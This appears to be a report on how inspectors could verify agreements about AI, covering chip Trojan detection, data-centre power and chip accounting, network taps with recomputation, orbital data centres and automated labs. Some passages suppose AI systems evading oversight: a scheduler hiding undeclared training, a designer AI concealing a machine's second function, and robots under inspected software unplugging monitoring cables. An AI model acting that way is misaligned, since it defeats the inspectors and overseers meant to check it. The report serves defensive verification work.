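X-rays show the shapes inside a closed case, so software can compare each unit with an image of the reference and mark any object that doesn't belong. X-rays can also show that a chip has the right outline and connections. *Absorption and Phase-Contrast Microtomography Using Direct X-Ray Detection* (2026) describes a three-dimensional scan of an amplifier chip, about 3 millimeters across, that used an off-the-shelf image sensor. The scan took a little over four hours and showed the metal terminals and wires, but its resolution of about 21 micrometers is hundreds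 of times too coarse to show a modern transistor.

Inspectors can also run the product and measure what it does. This is a good way to check the declared function, but a product may behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. Anyone who took one of the engines apart would have found working pollution controls. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy when they drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and published their results in 2014. Inspectors could do the same by testing products where customers use them, at times the product's software can't predict.

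Inspectors learn the most about a product by taking it fully apart. They open the case, compare every part with the declared parts list, follow each cable to both ends, copy the contents of the memory and set the chips aside for a laboratory. If two people need a day for each robot, dismantling 295 robots would take 590 person-days, or a year's work for about three inspectors. Dismantling 2,590 would take about 26 inspectors a year and use up a quarter of the goods.

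A sensible plan for 10,000 units would therefore be to weigh all of them, X-ray about 2,590 and dismantle about 295. The X-rays would probably reveal a large object hidden in ten units, and dismantling could reveal small changes made to a hundred. But comparing units with a reference unit won't expose a hidden part if the reference came off the same line and contains that part too. Inspectors should dismantle the reference first, as thoroughly as they can, and keep it under their own seal.

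### Searching chips for hidden changes

Disassembly normally stops at the chips, which may contain billions of transistors. A chip with an altered circuit looks the same from the outside as an unaltered one, and ordinary tests can miss a function that only a rare signal activates. Engineers call such a malicious change a hardware Trojan. Most companies that design chips pay a separate factory, called a foundry, to make them, so researchers have mainly worried about someone changing the design at the foundry. In that case, the designer's file can serve as the trusted reference for checking the chip.

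In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this comparison on four real chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer manufacturing generations. One team made ten changes to each chip's design file, and a second team had to find them. The chips themselves were unaltered, but searching for a mismatch is the same task whether the change is in the chip or the file. The second team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software then compared the logic cells, the small standard circuits that make up the chip, with the file. Photographing each chip took 23 to 53 hours, and the comparison took a few hours more.

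The team found 37 of the 40 changes, or 92.5%. It also had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, about one in 6,600. A person could check that many pictures in a day. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. The software found all 16 cells that the first team had added in places meant to be empty. The three changes it missed were all cells on the 28-nanometer chip that the first team had swapped for a different type.

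In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same photographs, comparing the positions of the tiny metal contacts in each cell rather than whole pictures of cells. They found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that the earlier search had missed.

| Chip generation | Swapped cells found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Swapped cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
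|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

On the 65-nanometer chip, the software mistook bright specks in the photographs for contacts, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together. Neither method can catch every swap, because a few types of cell look alike in such images. Designers can avoid those types with almost no increase in chip area (0.013% in one 28-nanometer design).

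Since the examination destroys the chip, inspectors can use it only on a sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry might alter only some of the chips in a batch, such as a batch of 100 or more chips for bank login cards. If 5 chips in a batch of 100 were altered, inspectors would have to destroy 45 for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

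### Chips without a trusted design

Comparing a chip with its design file won't reveal a hidden circuit if the circuit is in the file too. This could happen if a plant's own AI system designed the controller chip. Inspectors would then have to work out what the circuit does from the chip alone.

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on this kind of reverse engineering. Technicians usually dissolve the plastic package with acid, then strip the chip one layer at a time and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software joins the photographs, identifies the wires and transistors, and reconstructs a diagram of the logic. Dust or uneven etching can ruin a layer, so a perfect result requires several copies of the same chip. Engineers call the finished diagram a "sea of gates", a huge network of simple logic elements with no labels showing what any group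 of them does.

The published work is also well behind the industry. Most studies that disclose a chip generation cover those from 180 to 28 nanometers, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover the next generation, and none cover the newest. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that current chips "cannot be properly verified". They also tried all 30 tools and datasets published with these papers, and could reproduce the main results with only seven. Government laboratories may be able to do more, but an inspectorate couldn't count on their help.

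X-rays could be used to inspect a chip without destroying it. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe a method that tilts a chip in the beam of a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and reconstructs the wiring from the way the rays scatter. They put a small flaw into the design file of a 16-nanometer chip, and it was obvious at once when they compared the file with the X-ray image. But the method is slow. A square 0.3 millimeters wide took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nanometers, and an area 40 micrometers wide took 60 hours at 19 nanometers. At those speeds, a chip one centimeter square would take almost four years at the coarser resolution and over 400 years at the finer one.

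Levi and Aeppli think that with brighter X-ray sources, imaging a whole chip of that size at a resolution of 250 nanometers could take under 30 hours. Resolution has already improved. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a 2024 image with a resolution of 4 nanometers, though the sample, cut from a chip, was less than 5 micrometers wide. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) presents faster ways to collect the data.

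Inspectors would prefer a machine that fits in their own laboratory. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, built one at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometers of a 130-nanometer chip at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometers. This took just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours for the same region with the previous detector. The team first had to thin the chip to about 12 micrometers, so it could not have gone back into a product.

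For now, inspectors can search older types of chip quite well if they have a design file they can trust, and small areas of newer ones if they know where to look. An agreement could therefore require older types wherever they are good enough. An air conditioner doesn't need an advanced chip to control its fan, for example, and a 90-nanometer controller would be much easier to check. This wouldn't work for a robot that runs a large AI model on board.

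### A machine that inspectors can open but not understand

Suppose a plant begins making a machine that an AI system designed, and the operator declares it as a sorter for scrap metal. It has 2,000 parts, and human engineers can't see the purpose of 300 of them. There is no public record of inspectors facing such a machine, but the argument that they would be stuck is simple:

1. Inspectors can trace the parts, so they can find out what the machine consists of.
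2. They can't tell from the parts what the machine can do.
3. The only full explanation comes from the AI system that designed it.

They would therefore have to take the designer's word for what the machine is for.

Tracing works best for parts that the plant buys from suppliers, but even perfect tracing wouldn't be enough to establish what a product is and what it can do. In the 2021 story about automated factories, people could follow a component along its whole supply chain and still not know its purpose.

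It can be hard to work out what a circuit does from its parts. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a program to evolve a circuit that could distinguish a high tone from a low one. The program tried thousands of random variations on a reprogrammable chip and kept the ones that worked best. Thompson had a complete record of the resulting circuit and could easily test whether it distinguished the tones, but the wiring diagram didn't explain how it did so. Some of the cells the circuit needed had no wired connection to the rest of it.

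But inspectors can learn more from parts than the argument implies, because physics limits what any machine can do. Its battery limits how far it can travel, and its motors limit how hard it can push. A machine can't release a toxic chemical if it has no supply of it and no way to make it. Inspectors who don't understand the scrap sorter could still rule out many dangerous uses, though perhaps not all.

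People can also check an explanation without trusting its author, as mathematicians do with a stranger's proof. So having no explanation except the designer's is a serious problem only if nobody can test it.

### Ways to deal with AI-designed machines

One option is to allow only designs that people can follow. Each module would have one job, standard connections and a way to test it separately. Inspectors could decide whether a design qualifies by asking engineers who had never seen it to predict how it would behave in ten tests. But an AI system's best designs may work well because each part does several jobs, such as a frame that also carries coolant. Competing companies or countries would be reluctant to give up that advantage unless their rivals did too. Even if each module is easy to understand, a hidden function might depend on how the modules work together.

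Inspectors could instead accept a strange design if its documentation correctly predicts the results of tests. The designer would have to state what every part does and what would happen if someone removed it, for example that sorting would slow down by 12%. Inspectors would then remove randomly chosen parts and measure the effect. If the documentation is wrong about 5% of the parts, testing 59 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This works even with a dishonest designer, because the designer doesn't know which parts inspectors will test. But the documentation can be accurate and still omit a function. A coil might help to sort metal, as described, and also work as an antenna. Inspectors who removed it would confirm the prediction without learning about the antenna.

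Other AI systems could look for such second uses. They should come from a different developer and study the machine before reading the designer's explanation. Even so, models that learned from similar data may overlook the same things, and a reviewer that reports a possible weapon in every machine doesn't help inspectors. Engineers could test the reviewers by building machines with known hidden functions, mixing them with ordinary ones and counting the hits and false alarms, much as Puschner and colleagues did with chips. Inspectors should give more weight to warnings they can confirm on a workbench than to ones they can't follow.

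The most restrictive option is to let plants make only approved types of product. Aviation regulators already do this by examining the design of a new aircraft type closely, then checking that each aircraft matches it. Inspectors of automated factories could likewise spend months on one scrap sorter and then only compare the others with it, which is far easier than working out what each one could do. But a plant that invents a new machine every week could not wait months for each approval, and someone would still have to understand each new type well enough to approve it.

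For mass-produced goods, approved types look like the most practical choice, with test predictions and independent AI systems helping regulators to assess new designs. But a general-purpose robot that exactly matches its approved design can still be programmed to do almost anything. A machine that nobody can explain could stay in a fenced test site until somebody can. This would slow down the most inventive plants, where people would also have the most trouble noticing problems.

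### Software that changes after delivery

A robot that carries boxes during an inspection can be switched to a different task the next day by a software update, without any new parts. Ordinary products already change in this way. In September 2017, as Hurricane Irma approached Florida, Tesla sent a temporary update that gave extra range to some owners whose cars had been built with bigger batteries than the software allowed them to use. An inspector who had tested how far such a car could drive before the update would have underestimated its range, an error that examining the battery would have prevented.

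Updates can even change circuits. Karadağ and colleagues explain that some chips, called field-programmable gate arrays, get their function from a file they load each time they power on. Photographing every layer of such a chip would show what functions it could have, but not which it will have next month. Inspectors would need to read the file and know who can replace it.

An agreement could require robots' controllers to run only software that carries the inspectorate's digital signature, which the controller would check at every start. The technique is familiar, but the owner has the robot for years and can try to replace the controller or bypass the check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for enforcing AI agreements should make tampering evident, as the IAEA's methods do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. To meet that standard,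 the controller could sit in a sealed case, and inspectors would visit a random sample of customers to check the seals and read the controller's memory.

Signatures have the same weakness as program fingerprints, because a robot that runs on a general AI model can take on new tasks without new software. Physical limits are more reliable. A cleaning robot with weak motors can't lift heavy loads whatever its instructions, and one without a radio can't receive orders from a distance.

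Arms control offers another way around the problem. The START treaty counted every Soviet SS-18 missile as carrying ten warheads, however many were on board, so inspectors did not have to argue about each missile. An agreement on robots could similarly count each one according to the most dangerous thing its hardware would allow. Some harmless robots would then count against a country's quota, giving their makers a reason to build robots that physically can't do much more than their jobs require.

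## Inspecting AI data centers

Inspectors can establish fairly well how much computing an AI data center is able to do, but it is much harder to find out which computations it has run. They can count the chips, which are expensive, come in a few standard models and usually stay in one place for years. Together the chips also use too much electricity to overlook. The computations, however, produce no physical goods to examine. Their results leave the building as data on a cable and may leave no other trace.

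A data center can use the same chips for training and inference. Training adjusts an AI model repeatedly using large amounts of data, while inference runs the finished model, for example to answer customers' questions. An AI system that schedules a data center's work could fit undeclared training into spare hours, much as the scheduler at the robot-arm plant made gun mounts. Unlike that scheduler, it wouldn't need extra parts.

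### Following the electricity

Inspectors would start at the substation, where power enters the site, and follow the supply through the transformers and switchgear to the racks, the tall frames that hold the servers. They would check that every branch ends at declared equipment. They would need their own meters on each supply, including on-site generators, whose output the utility's meter doesn't measure. Whole-site metering is ready to use for rough checks, according to Ansari, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation.

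A hidden room of chips could be small. A thousand H100s fit into 125 servers, or about 30 racks with four servers each, and some newer racks hold 72 chips. Inspectors could compare the building's outside and inside measurements, as they would in a factory. Following pipes and cables would probably work better, because the chips need power, cooling and usually a data connection.

Inspectors could also use the cooling system to check the electricity meter. Water that warms by 10°C as it carries away 13 megawatts of heat has to flow at about 310 liters per second. Inspectors could clamp a flow meter to the outside of the main pipe and measure the water's temperature on the way in and out. If the building gives off more heat than the declared equipment produces, undeclared equipment is running too.

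Many data centers also contain ordinary servers, whose power use varies for unrelated reasons. An agreement could require operators to keep AI chips in separate halls with separate meters.

### Counting and identifying chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how US officials or accredited auditors could check that exported chips are where they should be. Before the visit, the operator sends a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the shipping records. On site, inspectors choose a random sample, compare the serial numbers with the list, and take photographs that record the time and place. They should also check that the sampled machines work, because a 2026 indictment over alleged chip smuggling suggests that labels alone are weak evidence.

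If inspectors sample chips from the operator's list, they can discover that declared chips are missing but not that there are undeclared ones. To find undeclared chips, they would also have to pick rack positions at random and check whether the chips there are on the list. As with finished products, if 100 of 10,000 chips are wrong, checking about 295 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones.

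Many AI chips also contain a secret key that identifies them electronically. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number and confirming the result with this electronic check. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the track record of such hardware security features mixed at best. Inspectors would do well to use both methods and open a few servers.

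A regulator could also ask a data center's owner to send chips to inspectors. It would pick a few serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald consider this method new but highly effective. It would suit a site that is hard to enter, as long as a person or machine there can remove the chips.

### A site with 10,000 declared chips

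Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's power. The declared chips should use 13 megawatts at full load. If the inspectors' meter shows 14.3 megawatts, the unexplained 1.3 megawatts could power 1,000 more chips.

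The result depends heavily on how much power each chip is assumed to draw. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or 1 kilowatt each. By that figure, 4.3 megawatts would be unexplained, enough for 4,300 more chips. Inspectors could find the right figure by metering a few racks themselves while the chips run at full load.

Mixed generations of chips make the meter harder to interpret. Suppose half of the 10,000 chips are H100s and half are a newer model that uses 2 kilowatts each, so the expected load is 16.5 megawatts. If the operator's list is slightly wrong and there are really 5,500 new chips and 4,500 old ones, the load will be 0.35 megawatts higher than expected. About 270 undeclared H100s would have the same effect, so an inspector can't tell from the meter whether the cause is a clerical error or hidden chips.

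Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity. *Mechanisms* gives an improvement of about 1.6-fold per year, so chips two years newer than the H100 would do about 2.6 times as much per watt. An unexplained 1.3 megawatts could then run chips with as much computing power as 2,560 H100s.

A shutdown test would avoid most of these problems. The operator would cut the power to every declared rack in a hall, and the load should fall to whatever the pumps, lights and network equipment use. If the load stayed a megawatt above that level, inspectors would know that something undeclared was running, even if they didn't know how much power each chip uses. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, turning off all 10,000 chips for an hour would cost $20,000, and the operator would then have to restart the interrupted work.

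### Cameras, seals and entrances

Once inspectors have a reliable count of the chips, they need to know that it stays correct. Cameras should point at the chips to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of at least one other, so that if someone tampers with one camera, another records it. They also mention a nuclear monitoring system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items.

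Seals should work better in AI data centers than in most factories, because a rack can run for months without anyone opening it. Inspectors could seal the rack doors and visit only when a seal breaks or a repair is due.

A finished data center also has less traffic than a factory, because it receives no raw materials and ships no goods. Servers rarely need to enter or leave except for repairs and upgrades. Ordinary fences and cameras are probably enough if inspectors can monitor them together with the operator.

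Some proposals for remote inspection assume that people are present in the data center. In one version, an employee carries a camera through the halls while an auditor gives directions over a video link. A fully automated site would instead need fixed cameras or a robot that the inspectors control.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can account for chip time as they would for a material. The draft superintelligence agreement described earlier would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so such a run would take around 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month and 87.6 million in a year. To rule out a forbidden run, the operator would have to account for more than 90% of the hours in a month, or more than 99%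 of those in a year.

An operator's schedule of jobs could be false, so inspectors need independent evidence of what the chips were doing, such as the electric current they drew. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes an experiment in which a probe attached to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detection program learned only from the current when the chip was idle or doing inference, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training, typically within 3 seconds.

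The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, inspectors at a site with 10,000 chips would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A rate based on one alarm is very uncertain, but a large site would need some way to filter out false alarms. The test model was also tiny by commercial standards, with 168 million parameters.

Kimpson's method depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out idling, the monitor signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. That failure would be obvious, but a dishonest recording could prevent the monitor from raising an alarm when it should. Inspectors should therefore supervise the recording and later run some known training to check that the monitor reacts.

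Another approach is to limit how quickly groups of chips can exchange data. Training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while sending a text answer to a customer requires very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes dividing a data center into groups of chips (128 per group, for example), with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. Each group could still answer questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

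Limiting the speed of network links may be the method best suited to physical inspection, because inspectors can check cables and network equipment without reading any of the operator's code. But it would also restrict permitted work with images and video, which needs faster links, and a new training method might make the limits obsolete.

### How ready the methods are

*Mechanisms* gives rough estimates of how feasible each step is and how long it would take to develop.

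| Step | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Watching the fence and entrances jointly | High | Under 2 years |
| Attaching sensors that measure chip activity | High | 1–3 years |
| Fitting a secure monitoring device next to the chips in a tamper-proof case | Medium | 2–5 years |

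Two other studies are similarly cautious about checking computations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues outline six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, taps on network cables, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect operators could get around all three until research advances considerably. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence, which need less preparation.

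The studies disagree about how much people would reveal. *Mechanisms* predicts that whistleblower programs and interviews would be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Automation would leave few technicians to interview, but inspectors could still interview the people who plan training runs, who usually work elsewhere. If AI systems took over the planning too, few people would be left to interview or to report violations.

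Researchers also disagree about which sites to cover. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers, so inspectors would have to check small sites as well. If that assumption is right, an inspectorate would need far more people than it would for the large sites alone.

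Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and five include tamper-proof cameras, but only three include rerunning declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitored sites to be controllable because, as a last resort, power to a whole site can be cut at a single point. They worry more about undiscovered chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly says that checks on chip use can't reveal research in small, secret data centers.

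### Recording fingerprints and repeating the work later

Several proposals from 2026 are meant for existing data centers whose operators and inspectors don't trust each other's chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose network taps, devices that read all the data passing between a data center and the outside world. Each tap computes digital fingerprints of the data and sends only those to the inspectors. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the taps part of a larger system:

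1. A customer's request enters through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way.
2. The tap sends fingerprints of this traffic to both the operator and the inspectors, who store them. The operator keeps the data.
3. Days or months later, the inspectors choose some of the fingerprints at random.
4. The operator loads the matching data into isolated computers in a guarded part of the data center, along with the model and settings that it says it used.
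5. These computers check that the data match the fingerprints, then repeat the computation. If they get the same answer, they also check whether the work was allowed.
6. Only a short result, in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand, leaves the isolated computers.

The fingerprints prevent the operator from swapping in harmless-looking data after learning what inspectors want to see. The operator, the inspectors and a third party each supply their own computers for the repeat run, and a result comes out only if the outputs from all three sets match. Simple glass splitters send the same light signal to both sides. Either side can examine a splitter under a microscope, which is much easier than searching a chip for hidden changes.

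Repeating a computation exactly takes some care because AI chips round numbers, so the result can change slightly with the order in which the chips add them. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Other computers can then reproduce the same rounding.

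The inspectors only need to repeat a small share of the work. As with altered products, if 1% of the records are false, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a false one, regardless of the data center's size. The forbidden training run in the earlier example would use about 0.8% of a year's chip-hours, so about 380 checks would give a 95% chance of catching it if each record covers the same amount of chip time.

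Cankaya also considers replacing the isolated computers with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). At that speed, 300 proofs would take 67 hours on one chip, or about two hours on 32 chips. That seems practical for a sample, although the technique does not yet exactly reproduce how AI chips round numbers.

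Similar taps are already in commercial use. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp trading traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a demonstration device for AI data centers would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Taps around groups of a few hundred chips would be enough to monitor inference. Training is harder to monitor because inspectors would have to cover a much larger group of chips or tap the very fast links between chips.

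Cankaya has rival governments in mind, but the same setup could help a company that suspects its own AI system of misbehaving. The company could read its own data, so it wouldn't need most of the protections for secrets. It would mainly need to keep the taps and the repeat computers out of reach of the AI system that runs the data center.

### Why someone still has to check the cables

A tap records only the data that pass through it, so the fingerprints are good evidence only if every data cable from the monitored servers goes through a tap and nobody has changed the wiring since. Inspectors have to trace the cables and look behind the racks to confirm this.

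Cankaya's draft therefore assumes constant monitoring of the perimeter, the wiring of the taps, who enters the data center and which devices they touch. Inspectors would also make random checks of the optical parts, sensors, seals and device origins. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that hardware is untouched unless they physically guard it.

A lights-out data center would have so few visitors that monitoring them would be easy. But a maintenance robot can also unplug a tapped cable, and the software that directs the robot may be part of the system under inspection. Inspectors could put the tapped cables in a locked enclosure that the robot can't open, with a camera on the door.

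A check can fail because a chip made an error or the software has a bug, even if the operator didn't cheat. Cankaya recommends learning what ordinary faults look like before the system goes into use and agreeing in advance on how to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise an operator could dismiss every violation as a malfunction, and inspectors could accuse an honest operator whenever something malfunctioned.

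### Trade secrets and security

An AI company's most valuable secret may be its model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model, and the company can't get them back. The servers that hold the weights also process customers' private data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that in some situations governments would guard weights and code as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

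Operators could reasonably worry that the inspectors' devices might spy on them or sabotage their chips. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, openly published designs. Operators could scan the devices, take a random sample apart and physically limit how much data they can send. Their staff could also accompany the inspectors throughout, as hosts do in nuclear arms control.

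In Cankaya's system, confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The operator receives a copy of everything the taps send out and can recompute the fingerprints to check that the taps send nothing else. Cankaya aims for a total cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, 1% would be $3 million.

These safeguards look sensible, but they would have to withstand the world's best intelligence services, and the full system exists only as a design. A cautious operator could begin by accepting meters, chip counts and cameras aimed at the racks, none of which requires access to code or weights. These checks reveal how much computing power the operator has. A company or an army may also want to keep that secret, although outsiders can already estimate it for the largest sites.

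Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. Covering only very large computing projects would reduce this risk, but it would leave out the small data centers that Harack and colleagues think need to be inspected.

### Data centers that people rarely enter

AI chips fail rarely enough that a data center can run without people for long periods. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year. Other parts fail too, but a robot that could swap whole servers might do much of the routine work.

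Inspectors could still check such a site if each replacement followed a fixed procedure. The robot would bring the failed server to a hatch, and inspectors or their cameras would record its serial numbers before a new server went in. The number of chips inside would stay the same unless the operator declared an expansion. Inspectors could also have the robot bring other servers to the hatch for spot checks.

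Some cooling systems immerse servers in tanks of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. To examine a server, someone has to open the tank, lift the server out and let it drain, which makes random checks slower. It would be easier to count the chips as the operator loads the servers into the tank, then seal the lid and put a meter on the tank's power cable.

Operators can also seal an entire data center. In 2018 Microsoft sank a nitrogen-filled steel cylinder with more than 800 servers off Orkney, in northern Scotland, and left it on the seabed for two years. It later reported that the servers failed one eighth as often as similar ones on land. A container like this could suit inspectors if they watched the operator load and close it, because nobody could add chips without opening it. While it was sealed, however, they would have to rely on the power and data cables to learn what the servers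 were doing.

### Data centers in orbit

Inspectors have the least access to a data center in space. On October 1, 2026, Google launched a prototype, a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its AI chips (Maxwell, 2026, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*). The company plans a year of experiments (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). Four chips would probably fall well below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents that the draft superintelligence agreement sets outside monitored facilities.

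Larger satellites could exceed the limit. SpaceX has designed a 150-kilowatt satellite called AI1, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). If all of that power went to H100s and their servers, it would run about 115 chips, seven times the limit. A French-based, UAE-financed group wants to launch 50 Earth observation satellites with AI on board, according to Amir's *Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center* (2026).

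The best time to inspect a satellite data center would be before launch. Inspectors could count and identify every chip, measure the satellite's power use at full load, and list its antennas and laser links. They could install a sealed monitoring device, then stay with the satellite until the rocket took off. If a company launched many satellites of the same design, inspectors could take one apart and compare the rest with it.

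After launch, the chip count would be more reliable than on the ground, because adding a chip would require another spacecraft. Outsiders could also check a satellite's power limit from the size of its solar panels. If the panels convert 30% of the sunlight that reaches them, a 150-kilowatt satellite needs about 370 square meters of panels, which telescopes or other satellites should be able to see.

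Inspectors would still have trouble finding out what the chips were computing. The operator could send up new software at any time. Taps at ground stations would record traffic to and from Earth but miss data that satellites sent one another by laser. No one could visit to repair a broken sensor or look at a suspicious cable. An agreement could require a satellite's chips to shut down whenever its monitoring device stopped reporting, and inspectors would have to test that shutdown before launch.

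## Inspecting automated laboratories

An automated laboratory can run experiments for six months on less than a bucket of liquid, so inspectors have much less to weigh and count than in a robot factory. In a self-driving laboratory, software reads the results of one experiment and chooses the next. In a cloud laboratory, robots carry out experiments that customers submit over the internet. A cloud laboratory can also be self-driving if its customer is an AI system.

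Cloud laboratories are still uncommon, according to the forum post *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*. The post quotes an official US definition of them as highly automated laboratories that can do many kinds of life-science work and that people can operate remotely through software. This software coordinates the instruments, robots and chemical stocks, according to The Scientist's *How Cloud Labs and Remote Research Shape Science*. The same system therefore does the work and keeps the records, as in many automated factories.

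### GPT-5 at a laboratory in Boston

The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks runs a cloud laboratory in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 directed experiments there for six months. The aim was to make a test protein more cheaply, using an extract of burst bacteria instead of living cells. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published one.

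Each experiment took place on a plastic plate with 384 tiny wells. GPT-5 proposed what to put in each well, a program checked that the laboratory could physically carry out the design, and Ginkgo's software turned it into instructions for the machines. Robot arms and a track moved the plate between carts that each held one instrument. The machines mixed the ingredients, usually kept the plate warm for 20 hours, and measured how much protein had formed. GPT-5 then analyzed the results, wrote notes on its reasoning and designed the next batch.

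People still did a lot of the work around the experiments. Ginkgo's staff made the bacterial extract, mixed the chemical stocks, and loaded and unloaded the machines. Smith and colleagues credit eight people with the loading and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. Staff also wrote all the machine protocols, because the team chose not to let GPT-5 write them. When GPT-5 suggested new ingredients, the team had to find and buy them, so a person would at least have seen an odd request.

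The plate designs got less human attention. In the first three rounds, another language model critiqued them. In the next two, the team picked at random from the designs that had passed the automatic check. Two of the 480 plates had serious flaws that the team discovered only after running them. In one, GPT-5 had changed a volume that was supposed to be fixed, and the check had missed it. In the other, a unit-conversion bug left only two sugars in every well.

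Emerald Cloud Lab, an older business, sells remote experiments to human researchers. Customers design and control their experiments through a digital interface, and the physical work happens at central sites, according to LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration*. The company receives the instructions but may not know an experiment's purpose, and the customer may be in another country. SIPRI (2025) describes cloud laboratories as a challenge for export controls, presumably because a customer who can use a machine remotely doesn't have to import one.

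### Why factory methods work less well

At 20 microliters per well, all 480 of GPT-5's plates held less than 4 liters in total. Small amounts can matter, though. Jonathan Tucker, a former UN weapons inspector, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* that a militarily significant quantity is several tons for chemical weapons but only kilograms for a biological agent.

A laboratory's most important product may be knowledge, which can leave as a computer file without passing through a gate. An automated laboratory can also do a lot of work during a short gap in monitoring. OpenAI claims that autonomous laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens.

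Inspectors can learn little about what a laboratory is doing from its equipment and building. In Iraq, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to monitor breweries, distilleries and dairies because their fermentation tanks could also grow dangerous microbes. UNSCOM (1995) lists 13 such places among 79 monitored sites. A laboratory made up of a few carts of instruments would be even harder to spot from outside than a brewery.

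Living things cause the most serious problem, because they multiply. The formula for material unaccounted for assumes that nothing grows inside the plant. Suppose someone takes 1 milliliter from a liter of bacteria that are doubling every half hour. The remaining bacteria replace the missing ones in under three seconds, so inspectors who counted the bacteria in the flask would find none missing. With enough food, the stolen bacteria can reach the original number in about five hours.

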